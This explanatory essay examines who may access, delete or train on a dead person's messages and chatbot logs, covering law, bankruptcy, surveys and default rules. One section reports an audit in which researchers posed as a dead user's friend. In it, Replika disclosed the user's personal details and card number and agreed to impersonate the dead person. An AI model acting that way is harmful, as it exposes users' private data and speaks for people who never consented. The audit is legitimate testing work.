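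An executor's access to chatbot logs may depend largely on whether a chat with a machine counts as a communication. veda.ng assumes that it does, in which case an executor needs the user's consent or a court order to read it. But the model law gives executors most other files by default, so if a court decided that a chatbot log was more like a private document than a message, an executor might get it without any sign that the user had agreed. People who confide in chatbots are unlikely to know that their privacy could depend on this classification.

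Encryption could stop both companies and relatives from reading a dead person's chats. OpenAI says it is developing encryption that would prevent anyone but the user, including OpenAI, from accessing chats. If it works as described, OpenAI could not train on a dead user's stored chats or sell them in readable form. It also could not provide readable copies to parents who wanted to know why their child had died, so they would need the child's unlocked phone or the key.

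### An audit of ChatGPT and Replika

Van Kempen and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond when someone mentions a death. The three researchers each opened an account with ChatGPT and one with Replika, a companion chatbot from Luka, the company behind the Mazurenko bot. They gave each chatbot a false name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. A day later they asked six questions, including what would happen to the chats after the user's death and whether the account could go to the user's children. For some questions, they posed as a friend of a user who had just died.

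ChatGPT referred requests to delete or transfer the account to OpenAI. It refused to reveal the dead user's details or impersonate them. But it indicated that someone with access to the account could delete the chat history without proving that the user was dead. Replika gave out the personal details and the card number, and agreed to impersonate the dead friend.

Six accounts are too few to show how either chatbot usually behaves, and the researchers call their work preliminary. They also ran the tests inside accounts that were already open, where anyone could have scrolled up to find the card number. Replika's disclosure is therefore less serious than it would be if a stranger could get the same answer from another account. The chatbot's impersonation of the dead user is more worrying, because there was no sign that the person had agreed to it.

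A chatbot's answers about deletion are also weak evidence of what its company does. Chatbots often answer questions about their own service wrongly, and a support team may follow different rules. The audit is more useful for showing what chatbots would tell a bereaved person. Someone who has just lost a friend may ask the chatbot before looking for a policy, and may delete a history that the family or a court later needs.

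### Training permission after the user dies

If a company trains on chats unless users opt out, a user's last setting stays in place after death. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for three years without changing the setting, and dies in March. Users who read in May that the company will start training a new model on their conversations in June can opt out, but her chats will be included unless someone else can act for her.

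Facebook's terms gave the company a licence to use what its members posted. In the German Facebook judgment, the court observed that such a licence, if valid at all, would continue after a member's death and cover the data that already existed. A company could similarly argue that permission to train outlasts the person who gave it.

But the heirs also take over the user's side of the contract, which should include the right to change the setting. The court left open whether heirs could actively use an account, by which it mainly meant posting and sending messages. Opting out of training is much closer to cancelling a subscription than to posting in a dead person's name. In the United States, the model law lets an executor ask a company to close the account. Whether that also keeps old chats out of future training depends on the company's policies.

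All of this assumes that heirs know the account exists and act before training begins. Families usually find out about a bank account from letters or statements, but a free chatbot account may leave no trace outside a locked phone.

Companies can reduce the problem by applying new terms only to chats that users start or resume after the change. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Users who had already died could not resume a chat, so their conversations stayed out of the training data. A company that applied such terms to every stored chat would count dead users as agreeing because they hadn't opted out.

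Some evidence suggests that many people would not agree to AI training on their data after they die. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 2,749 people in Japan about AI personalities made from dead people's data. Only about 20% would allow commercial use of their data after death, even if a company paid them for it while they were alive. More people might accept general training, since it is less personal than an imitation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an unchanged setting as strong evidence of consent.

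### When a chatbot company fails

Permission given to one company can also pass to another. In November 2026, reports of Character.AI's bankruptcy raised fears about what would happen to its chat records. EPIC's *Seoul Economic Daily*, a summary of one such report, cites Calli Schroeder, who leads the privacy group's AI work, as saying that people tell humanlike chatbots far more than they would otherwise disclose. She said their chats also contain information about others, such as complaints about relatives or an acquaintance's sexual orientation.

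US bankruptcy law gives customers some protection. If a company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with a judge's approval after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman. But many policies expressly allow a transfer if the business is sold, so the promise gives those customers little help. The legal definition of personal information also focuses on names, addresses, account numbers and similar details that customers provided about themselves, which makes it a poor fit for a confession and a worse one for a secret about someone else. Schroeder wants Congress to specify how the bankruptcy code protects personal information when a company sells it as an asset.

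When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, officials urged people to delete their data before the sale, and about 1.9 million of some 15 million customers asked the company to do so. Dead customers could not ask, so their data stayed unless a relative knew about the account and could get into it. Relatives would face the same difficulty with chat logs, with the added risk that a buyer might want the logs mainly as training text.

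Families who want to keep the logs have the opposite worry, that a company with no buyer may switch off its servers and delete everything. An heir with a good legal claim to a dead brother's conversations would have to make that claim before the shutdown, when the company would have few staff left to answer it.

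## Whose consent should count, and what rules would follow?

When a chatbot company closes, a dead user's heirs, the liquidator and a buyer may each claim the right to decide what happens to the conversations. The user's own consent would matter most, but the user can no longer give it. Other people can each give some kind of permission, but only for part of what the messages contain.

### What the writer agreed to

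Express consent means a recorded statement that covers the use in question, for instance in a will, a deed of gift or a company's form. It is the best justification for using someone's own words. It can even justify training a general model, as long as the writer understood that nobody could remove the letters afterwards.

Consent to one use does not cover every other use. Spitale and Germani give the example of someone who would not mind relatives reading their diary but would object to an AI system using it to generate new statements. OpenAI made a similar distinction after Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. OpenAI temporarily cut off the service's access to its GPT-3 model, citing concerns about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent.

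A writer can consent only for herself. Ruth could have let a company train on her emails, but she could not have given up Tom's interest in keeping his drinking private.

Express consent is also rare. When Morse and Birnhack surveyed 478 Israeli internet users in 2017, 18% knew about Facebook's or Google's digital-legacy tools and 6% had activated one. Peacock (2025), in *When the Dead Text Back*, says that most Americans die without a will, and that lower-income people, women, and Black and multiracial Americans are less likely than others to have one. Most Australians have no will either, according to the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Digging your own digital grave* (2020). It also describes a survey of about 200 members of an information security association, in which even these specialists had not prepared for what might happen to their data.

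### Consent inferred from what people did

When a writer left no recorded statement, people look for clues in how the writer behaved. A woman who tied up her letters with a note saying "for the children" clearly wanted her children to read them, and a search program on their own computer only makes the reading easier, but the note isn't evidence that she wanted strangers to read them.

Most clues are weaker than that. People keep letters out of affection, habit or a dislike of sorting through old things. *Post mortem information management* reports on two studies of when people find it appropriate for others to see their data. The answers varied widely between people and depended on who would see the data and what kind it was. The studies also added to the evidence that people's behavior does not reflect what they say they want. An unused deletion setting therefore tells us little about what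 the account's owner wanted.

It is hardest to infer the wishes of people who died before anyone could have imagined training a language model. Guesses about what they would have said tend to suit whoever is guessing, so it is safer to compare the new use with uses they accepted. A man who gave his letters to a public library in 1970, for example, expected strangers to find, read and quote them. A search tool helps the same kind of reader do the same things, although it makes private facts much easier to combine, so his gift is some evidence that he would have accepted retrieval. Training a commercial model has no close equivalent among the uses he knew, so the gift is not evidence either way about whether he would have accepted that.

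### Heirs, recipients and archives

Heirs need to read some messages to find insurance policies, cancel subscriptions and tell friends about the death. *Beyond the Grave*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls the post-mortem right to privacy misguided and argues that courts should be more willing to let executors read the contents of messages in several situations. In *Better Left Forgotten*, Kreiczer-Levy and Donyets-Kedar (2019) take nearly the opposite position, arguing that some social media and other digital assets should not be inherited at all.

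The case for letting heirs consent weakens when they want something for themselves, such as money or a griefbot. Even heirs who act out of love can want something different from what the dead person wanted. Orita and Yuasa found in 2020 that Japanese university students wanted to keep the accounts of people close to them but wanted their own erased after death. Relatives who feel the same way would keep accounts that the students wanted erased.

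Relatives can also authorise statements that the dead never made. In 2025, the family of Chris Pelkey, a road-rage victim, used AI to make a video for his killer's sentencing in Arizona, in which a likeness of him spoke forgivingly to the killer. The family's permission could not make the statement his, even though they may have known better than anyone what he would have said.

The recipient of a letter has a different claim, because the writer chose to trust that person. This justifies rereading the letter, searching it at home and perhaps showing it to a biographer, but putting it into a public chatbot would break that trust. Recipients can consent to the use of their own replies, and their refusal should carry a lot of weight, because a correspondence is often hard to understand without the replies.

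An archive's decision is not consent. It holds papers on terms that someone else accepted, and it can reasonably decide how to carry out those terms with new tools such as transcription and search. If everyone connected with a letter is long dead, somebody still has to decide, and an archivist is better placed to do so than a company that wants the text. But an archive short of money for scanning also has an interest in saying yes, and a donor's silence does not give it permission. Clauses like Virginia's help only with future gifts.

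### Survey evidence on simulating the dead

In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in an online experiment about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are considering a service that would use her texts, recordings and pictures to recreate her as a "virtual android". Respondents rated how socially acceptable this would be, first without knowing her wishes and then assuming her parents agreed. Finally, about half learned that Catherine had agreed to it while alive, and the rest learned that she had refused.

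| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her wishes | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her parents agreed | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| Catherine had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| Catherine had refused | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |

Catherine's own agreement made far more difference to respondents than her parents' did. Most respondents also treated silence much like a refusal. Even when she had agreed, a quarter found the plan unacceptable, so for some people consent is not enough.

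When respondents imagined themselves in her place, 59% would not want their friends to recreate them and 28% would agree. Only 17% would agree if they were her parents. Relatives who had to decide would therefore be more cautious than the dead person, whereas the Japanese students' answers suggested the opposite. This makes it risky to assume that relatives always err in the same direction.

The sample was small, and everyone read the same story, about a young woman, a sudden death and an android. People might respond very differently to a text-only bot that a widower uses in private.

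A larger survey, of 2,749 people in Japan, asked whether they would let internet companies publish their accounts, emails and posts after death, and which of eight uses they would accept. Overall, fewer than 10% would let the public read their data, and 4% to 5% would accept an AI system that answered other users' questions based on their posts. Among the 417 respondents aged 18 to 29, 19% accepted public reading and 11% accepted the AI system if the company paid them while they were alive. The figure of about 20% that van Kempen and colleagues give for paid commercial use fits only some groups, such as these youngest respondents.

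The survey took place before most people had used a chatbot, and some respondents may have said no because they could not imagine the service. Attitudes may also depend on how long ago someone died. Another Japanese survey, of 1,000 people in February 2025, found that between 30% and 40% were receptive to AI-generated images and videos of historical figures, people from the early twentieth century or their own ancestors, while fewer accepted AI chat.

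Most of the 1,020 Australians who took part in *Data After Death* (Reeves, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2024) wanted some control over how others manage and share their data after they die, according to van Kempen and colleagues. Van Kempen and colleagues also describe a 2023 survey of 165 people in Dublin, most of whom thought that data remains personal after its owner dies.

Neither the Catherine experiment nor the Japanese survey of 2,749 people covered training a general model. A person who hates the idea of an android with her face might not mind her emails making up a billionth of a training set. Another might accept the android because her family would control it, but object to the training because nobody could withdraw her emails. Using either study to argue for or against general training is therefore guesswork.

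### Van Kempen's three principles

Van Kempen and colleagues propose that chatbot companies adopt three principles. The first is a right to be forgotten. After a user's death, or after a period of inactivity the user had chosen, the company would delete the user's data and remove the data's influence from its models. Preferably, a contact the user had named would confirm the death.

Companies can delete stored chats, but they usually cannot keep a promise to remove the data's influence from a large model. Higa, Bedikian and Costa likewise argue in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* (2025) that generative AI has undermined this right, which people could once exercise fairly easily. It would be more honest for companies to tell users beforehand that the effects of earlier training will remain, and to stop using their data for any new model from the date of death.

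The second principle is inheritance. Heirs could have the data deleted, receive it, or be paid its value without seeing it. The last option protects the user's secrets from the family, but it gives the family a reason to sell them to someone else. The family would also make very little, since 3,000 messages would sell for about $50 at the price Google bid for Spirit Airlines' messages, which was less than two cents each.

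The third principle covers people who donate their data for research or another public purpose. An agreement would state the purpose, protect the donor's dignity and surviving relatives, and set a term such as five or ten years, after which the parties would renew the agreement or delete the data. A fixed term works well for a retrieval store but not for training, which nobody can undo when the term ends. Van Kempen and colleagues also mention agreements of unlimited length, and only those describe training accurately.

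Even with better contracts, the people who donate their messages will not be typical. In the large Japanese survey, men, young adults and heavy internet users were the most willing to allow posthumous uses, so a model trained on donated messages would learn much less about how older women write to their sisters. Each donor can also give only their own side of a conversation.

### A right for estates to delete

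In *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (Boston College Law Review, 2025), Haneman proposes a right to delete a dead person's data. She prefers this to letting people forbid simulations in their wills, and thinks existing law probably deals well enough with unauthorised commercial simulations. According to *A Right to Be Left Dead*, Louisiana, for example, lets people block unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity, including digital replicas, for 50 years after death.

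Requiring companies to delete a mailbox is a clever choice because it restricts speech much less than a ban on imitating the dead. Such a ban would restrict what living people may say about the dead, and in the United States it would run into free speech law. As Peacock summarises the plan, the person in charge of the estate would have twelve months to use the right to deletion, and companies would have to decide in advance what to do with dead users' data.

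The strongest objection to a right of deletion is that it can destroy records other people need. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate could have asked OpenAI to erase the conversations that his mother's heirs want as evidence. The right would need an exception for material relevant to a legal claim, and probably a waiting period for others to come forward. Families also seem to worry more about losing data than about keeping too much. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (2026) analyses 800 Reddit posts about death and digital accounts, and the main risk was loss of data in 49.1% of them and financial loss in 15.8%. People who post on Reddit for help are not typical of the bereaved, but many of them were trying to get into an account before its contents disappeared.

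Twelve months is also a long time for a company that trains new models every few months. It could train on a dead woman's chats in the week after her funeral and delete them on request in the eleventh month. Deletion can also be slow. The National Law Review (2026) describes a platform whose terms let it keep private messages and photos for up to six months after someone deletes them. A duty to pause training as soon as the company learns of a death would prevent most of this use.

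### Consent from both sides of a griefbot

Spitale and Germani report that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose mutual consent for griefbots, meaning that the dead person must have agreed to supply the data and the living person must agree to use the bot. If the dead person left no answer, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would accept permission from the next of kin as a minimum.

The living user's consent matters because people can be offered a griefbot they never asked for. Spitale and Germani imagine a company that builds an avatar of someone's grandfather from whatever data it can find or buy, then offers the avatar to the family for $9.99 a month. A mutual consent rule would prohibit this.

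The rule is hard to apply in the most common case, in which a widow wants a bot of a husband who never mentioned the subject. If only his own consent counts, almost nobody who has died so far can be the subject of a griefbot. If his next of kin can consent for him, the widow gives both consents, which removes the mutual check. The rule also doesn't require consent from the friends whose messages are on his phone. And it doesn't obviously apply to general models, which have no particular user to give the second consent.

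### Free use once everyone has died

Archives already presume that people live for 100 years. A simple rule would let anyone use letters for any purpose once the writer, the recipient and everyone mentioned in them had been born more than 100 years ago. Users would not have to involve heirs or fill in forms, and a great many historical letters would become available.

This rule also overrides people who refused consent. If someone gave letters to a library on condition that no machine ever process them, that condition would lapse on a date set by the age of the youngest person mentioned. Supporters can reply that no instruction should bind the living forever, which is reasonable after a century but less convincing if the library promised a longer term.

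The University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead* makes a different complaint, that generative AI puts the dead to work and lets companies replace living workers with them. This worry about jobs is serious, but consent does not address it, because a screenwriter who loses work to a model is no better off even if every dead person in the training data had agreed to be included.

### Which default does less damage?

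Most people leave no instructions, so the default decides most cases. Their letters could be used under an opt-out rule, which lets anyone use letters unless the writer refused, but not under an opt-in rule, which requires the writer's permission.

A simple model shows which mistakes each rule makes. Let b be the benefit a person expects from the use, which is negative for someone who dislikes the idea, and let e be the cost of recording a wish. Under opt-in, only people with b > e bother to say yes. Under opt-out, only people with b < −e bother to say no. The mistakes are then:

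- opt-in leaves out people with 0 < b < e, who would have liked the use;
- opt-out includes people with −e < b < 0, who would have disliked it.

If e, the effort of changing the default, is small, wrongly including or excluding someone doesn't matter much, because the people affected hardly cared. But e is large for someone who has never heard of the setting, and effectively infinite for anyone who died before the choice existed. An opt-out rule gives these people no protection, while an opt-in rule excludes them all, even those who would gladly have agreed.

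As a rough estimate, suppose 1,000 people die and 6% have recorded a choice, as in the Israeli survey. If the other 940 feel about griefbots as the American respondents did, about 551 would object and 262 would agree. An opt-out rule would wrongly include the 551 who object, while an opt-in rule would wrongly exclude the 262 who agree. Opt-out therefore does less damage only if wrongly excluding someone is more than twice as bad as wrongly including someone.

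For private retrieval, wrongly refusing access may well do more harm than wrongly allowing it. A family that cannot search a dead father's email may lose the photographs, the insurance policy and the address of his oldest friend, while an unwanted search by his daughter stays within the family. The reverse is true for training a general model, because the developer loses almost nothing by leaving out one man's messages, and including them is permanent. The two uses therefore need different defaults, even though the count above comes from a survey about griefbots and the true shares for training are unknown.

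### Five cases

The cases below test four simple rules. Private retrieval means a search tool for people who may already read the papers, public retrieval means one that anyone can use, and training means training a general model. The table shows which of these uses each rule would permit today if the writer said nothing about AI.

| Case | Writer must opt in | Writer can opt out | Heirs decide | Free once all are presumed dead |
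|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier's letter from 1809 | None | All three | None, if nobody can trace the heirs | All three |
| Novelist's papers, closed until 2050 | None | All three, unless closure counts as a refusal | Whatever the estate accepts | None yet |
| Husband's texts | None | All three | All three, if his widow agrees | None yet |
| Failed firm's emails | None | All three | Depends on each dead employee's family | None yet |
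| Dead user's chatbot logs | None | All three | Whatever the heirs accept | None yet |

In every row, at least two of the four rules give different answers. Opt-in and opt-out give opposite answers whenever the writer left no instructions, and the answer under the heirs' rule depends on who survives the writer. Treating the three uses separately gives more sensible answers.

| Case | Private retrieval | Public retrieval | Training |
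|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier's letter from 1809 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novelist's papers | Archive staff only | After 2050, with checks for living people | No, unless the novelist agreed |
| Husband's texts | Yes, on the widow's own devices | No | No |
| Failed firm's emails | Yes, to settle the firm's affairs | Only what a court makes public | No |
| Dead user's chatbot logs | Whoever the user named, or a limited search | No | No, unless the user agreed to it after death |

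Suppose the soldier wrote home to his mother, and the letter reached a public archive with no conditions. Everyone in it has been dead for well over a century. An opt-in rule would protect him from a use he could not have imagined, but it would also permanently close almost all old letters to AI. Asking his heirs is hopeless, because if he had two children and every descendant also had two, the seventh generation alone would number 128. Copyright may still apply in some countries, but training on the letter would break no promise and violate no living person's privacy.

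The novelist died in 2015, leaving papers to a library under a deed that opens them to readers in 2050 but does not mention AI. Treating that silence as permission for training would defeat the deed, because people could question a model trained in 2026 long before 2050. Staff can still use a program on the library's own computers to catalogue the papers and find sensitive letters, if the deed lets staff read them. From 2050, the novelist's permission for readers supports a search tool but not training. Some letters may need to stay closed longer to protect other people. If a friend's letter describes the illness of a child born in 2005, the presumed-lifetime rule would keep that letter closed until 2105.

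The widow has the strongest claim to private use. Her husband sent many of the texts to her, and she should not need his written consent to search them on her laptop. She should ask his brother before using the messages between the two men with any AI system. Uploading the texts to a griefbot company goes beyond private retrieval because the company gets a copy. If her husband left no instructions, the mutual-consent rule either forbids the upload or lets her approve it alone. A reasonable compromise is to allow it for messages between her and her husband, on a service that keeps the bot private, deletes everything when she asks and trains no other model on the texts. A son who finds the bot distressing should not have to use it, but there seems to be no good reason to let him forbid his mother to have it.

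Suppose 300 people worked at the failed firm and 12 of them have died. The liquidator needs to search the emails to pay creditors and answer lawsuits, and staff could expect their employer to do that. Selling the archive for training is harder to justify. Under an opt-out rule, the living can object if someone tells them in time, but nobody will write to the families of the dead. Opt-in would be fairer but hardly practical. If 250 of the 300 agreed, a thread among five randomly chosen employees would still have about a 60% chance of including someone who had not (1 − (250/300)^5 ≈ 0.6). The buyer could instead take manuals, software code and other documents written for the business, and leave the messages out. An estate's right to delete might not help, because the account belonged to the employer.

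Chatbot logs have no second correspondent to protect, but they can be more intimate than a mailbox. Ashley observes in the William & Mary Law Review that what businesses know about people already rivals what their closest friends and partners know. If the user named someone to receive the logs, that person should have them. If not, relatives with a pressing question, such as whether a death was suicide, could ask a court to appoint someone to search the logs and hand over only the relevant conversations. The search might miss something, but it would expose far less than giving the family several years of chats.

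A dead user can't withdraw permission to train on their chats, so the company should treat that permission as lapsed unless the user had said it should continue. Companies often won't know that a user has died, but they can see when an account is inactive. They could leave a user's chats out of new training runs after, say, six months without a login, and include them again if the user returns.
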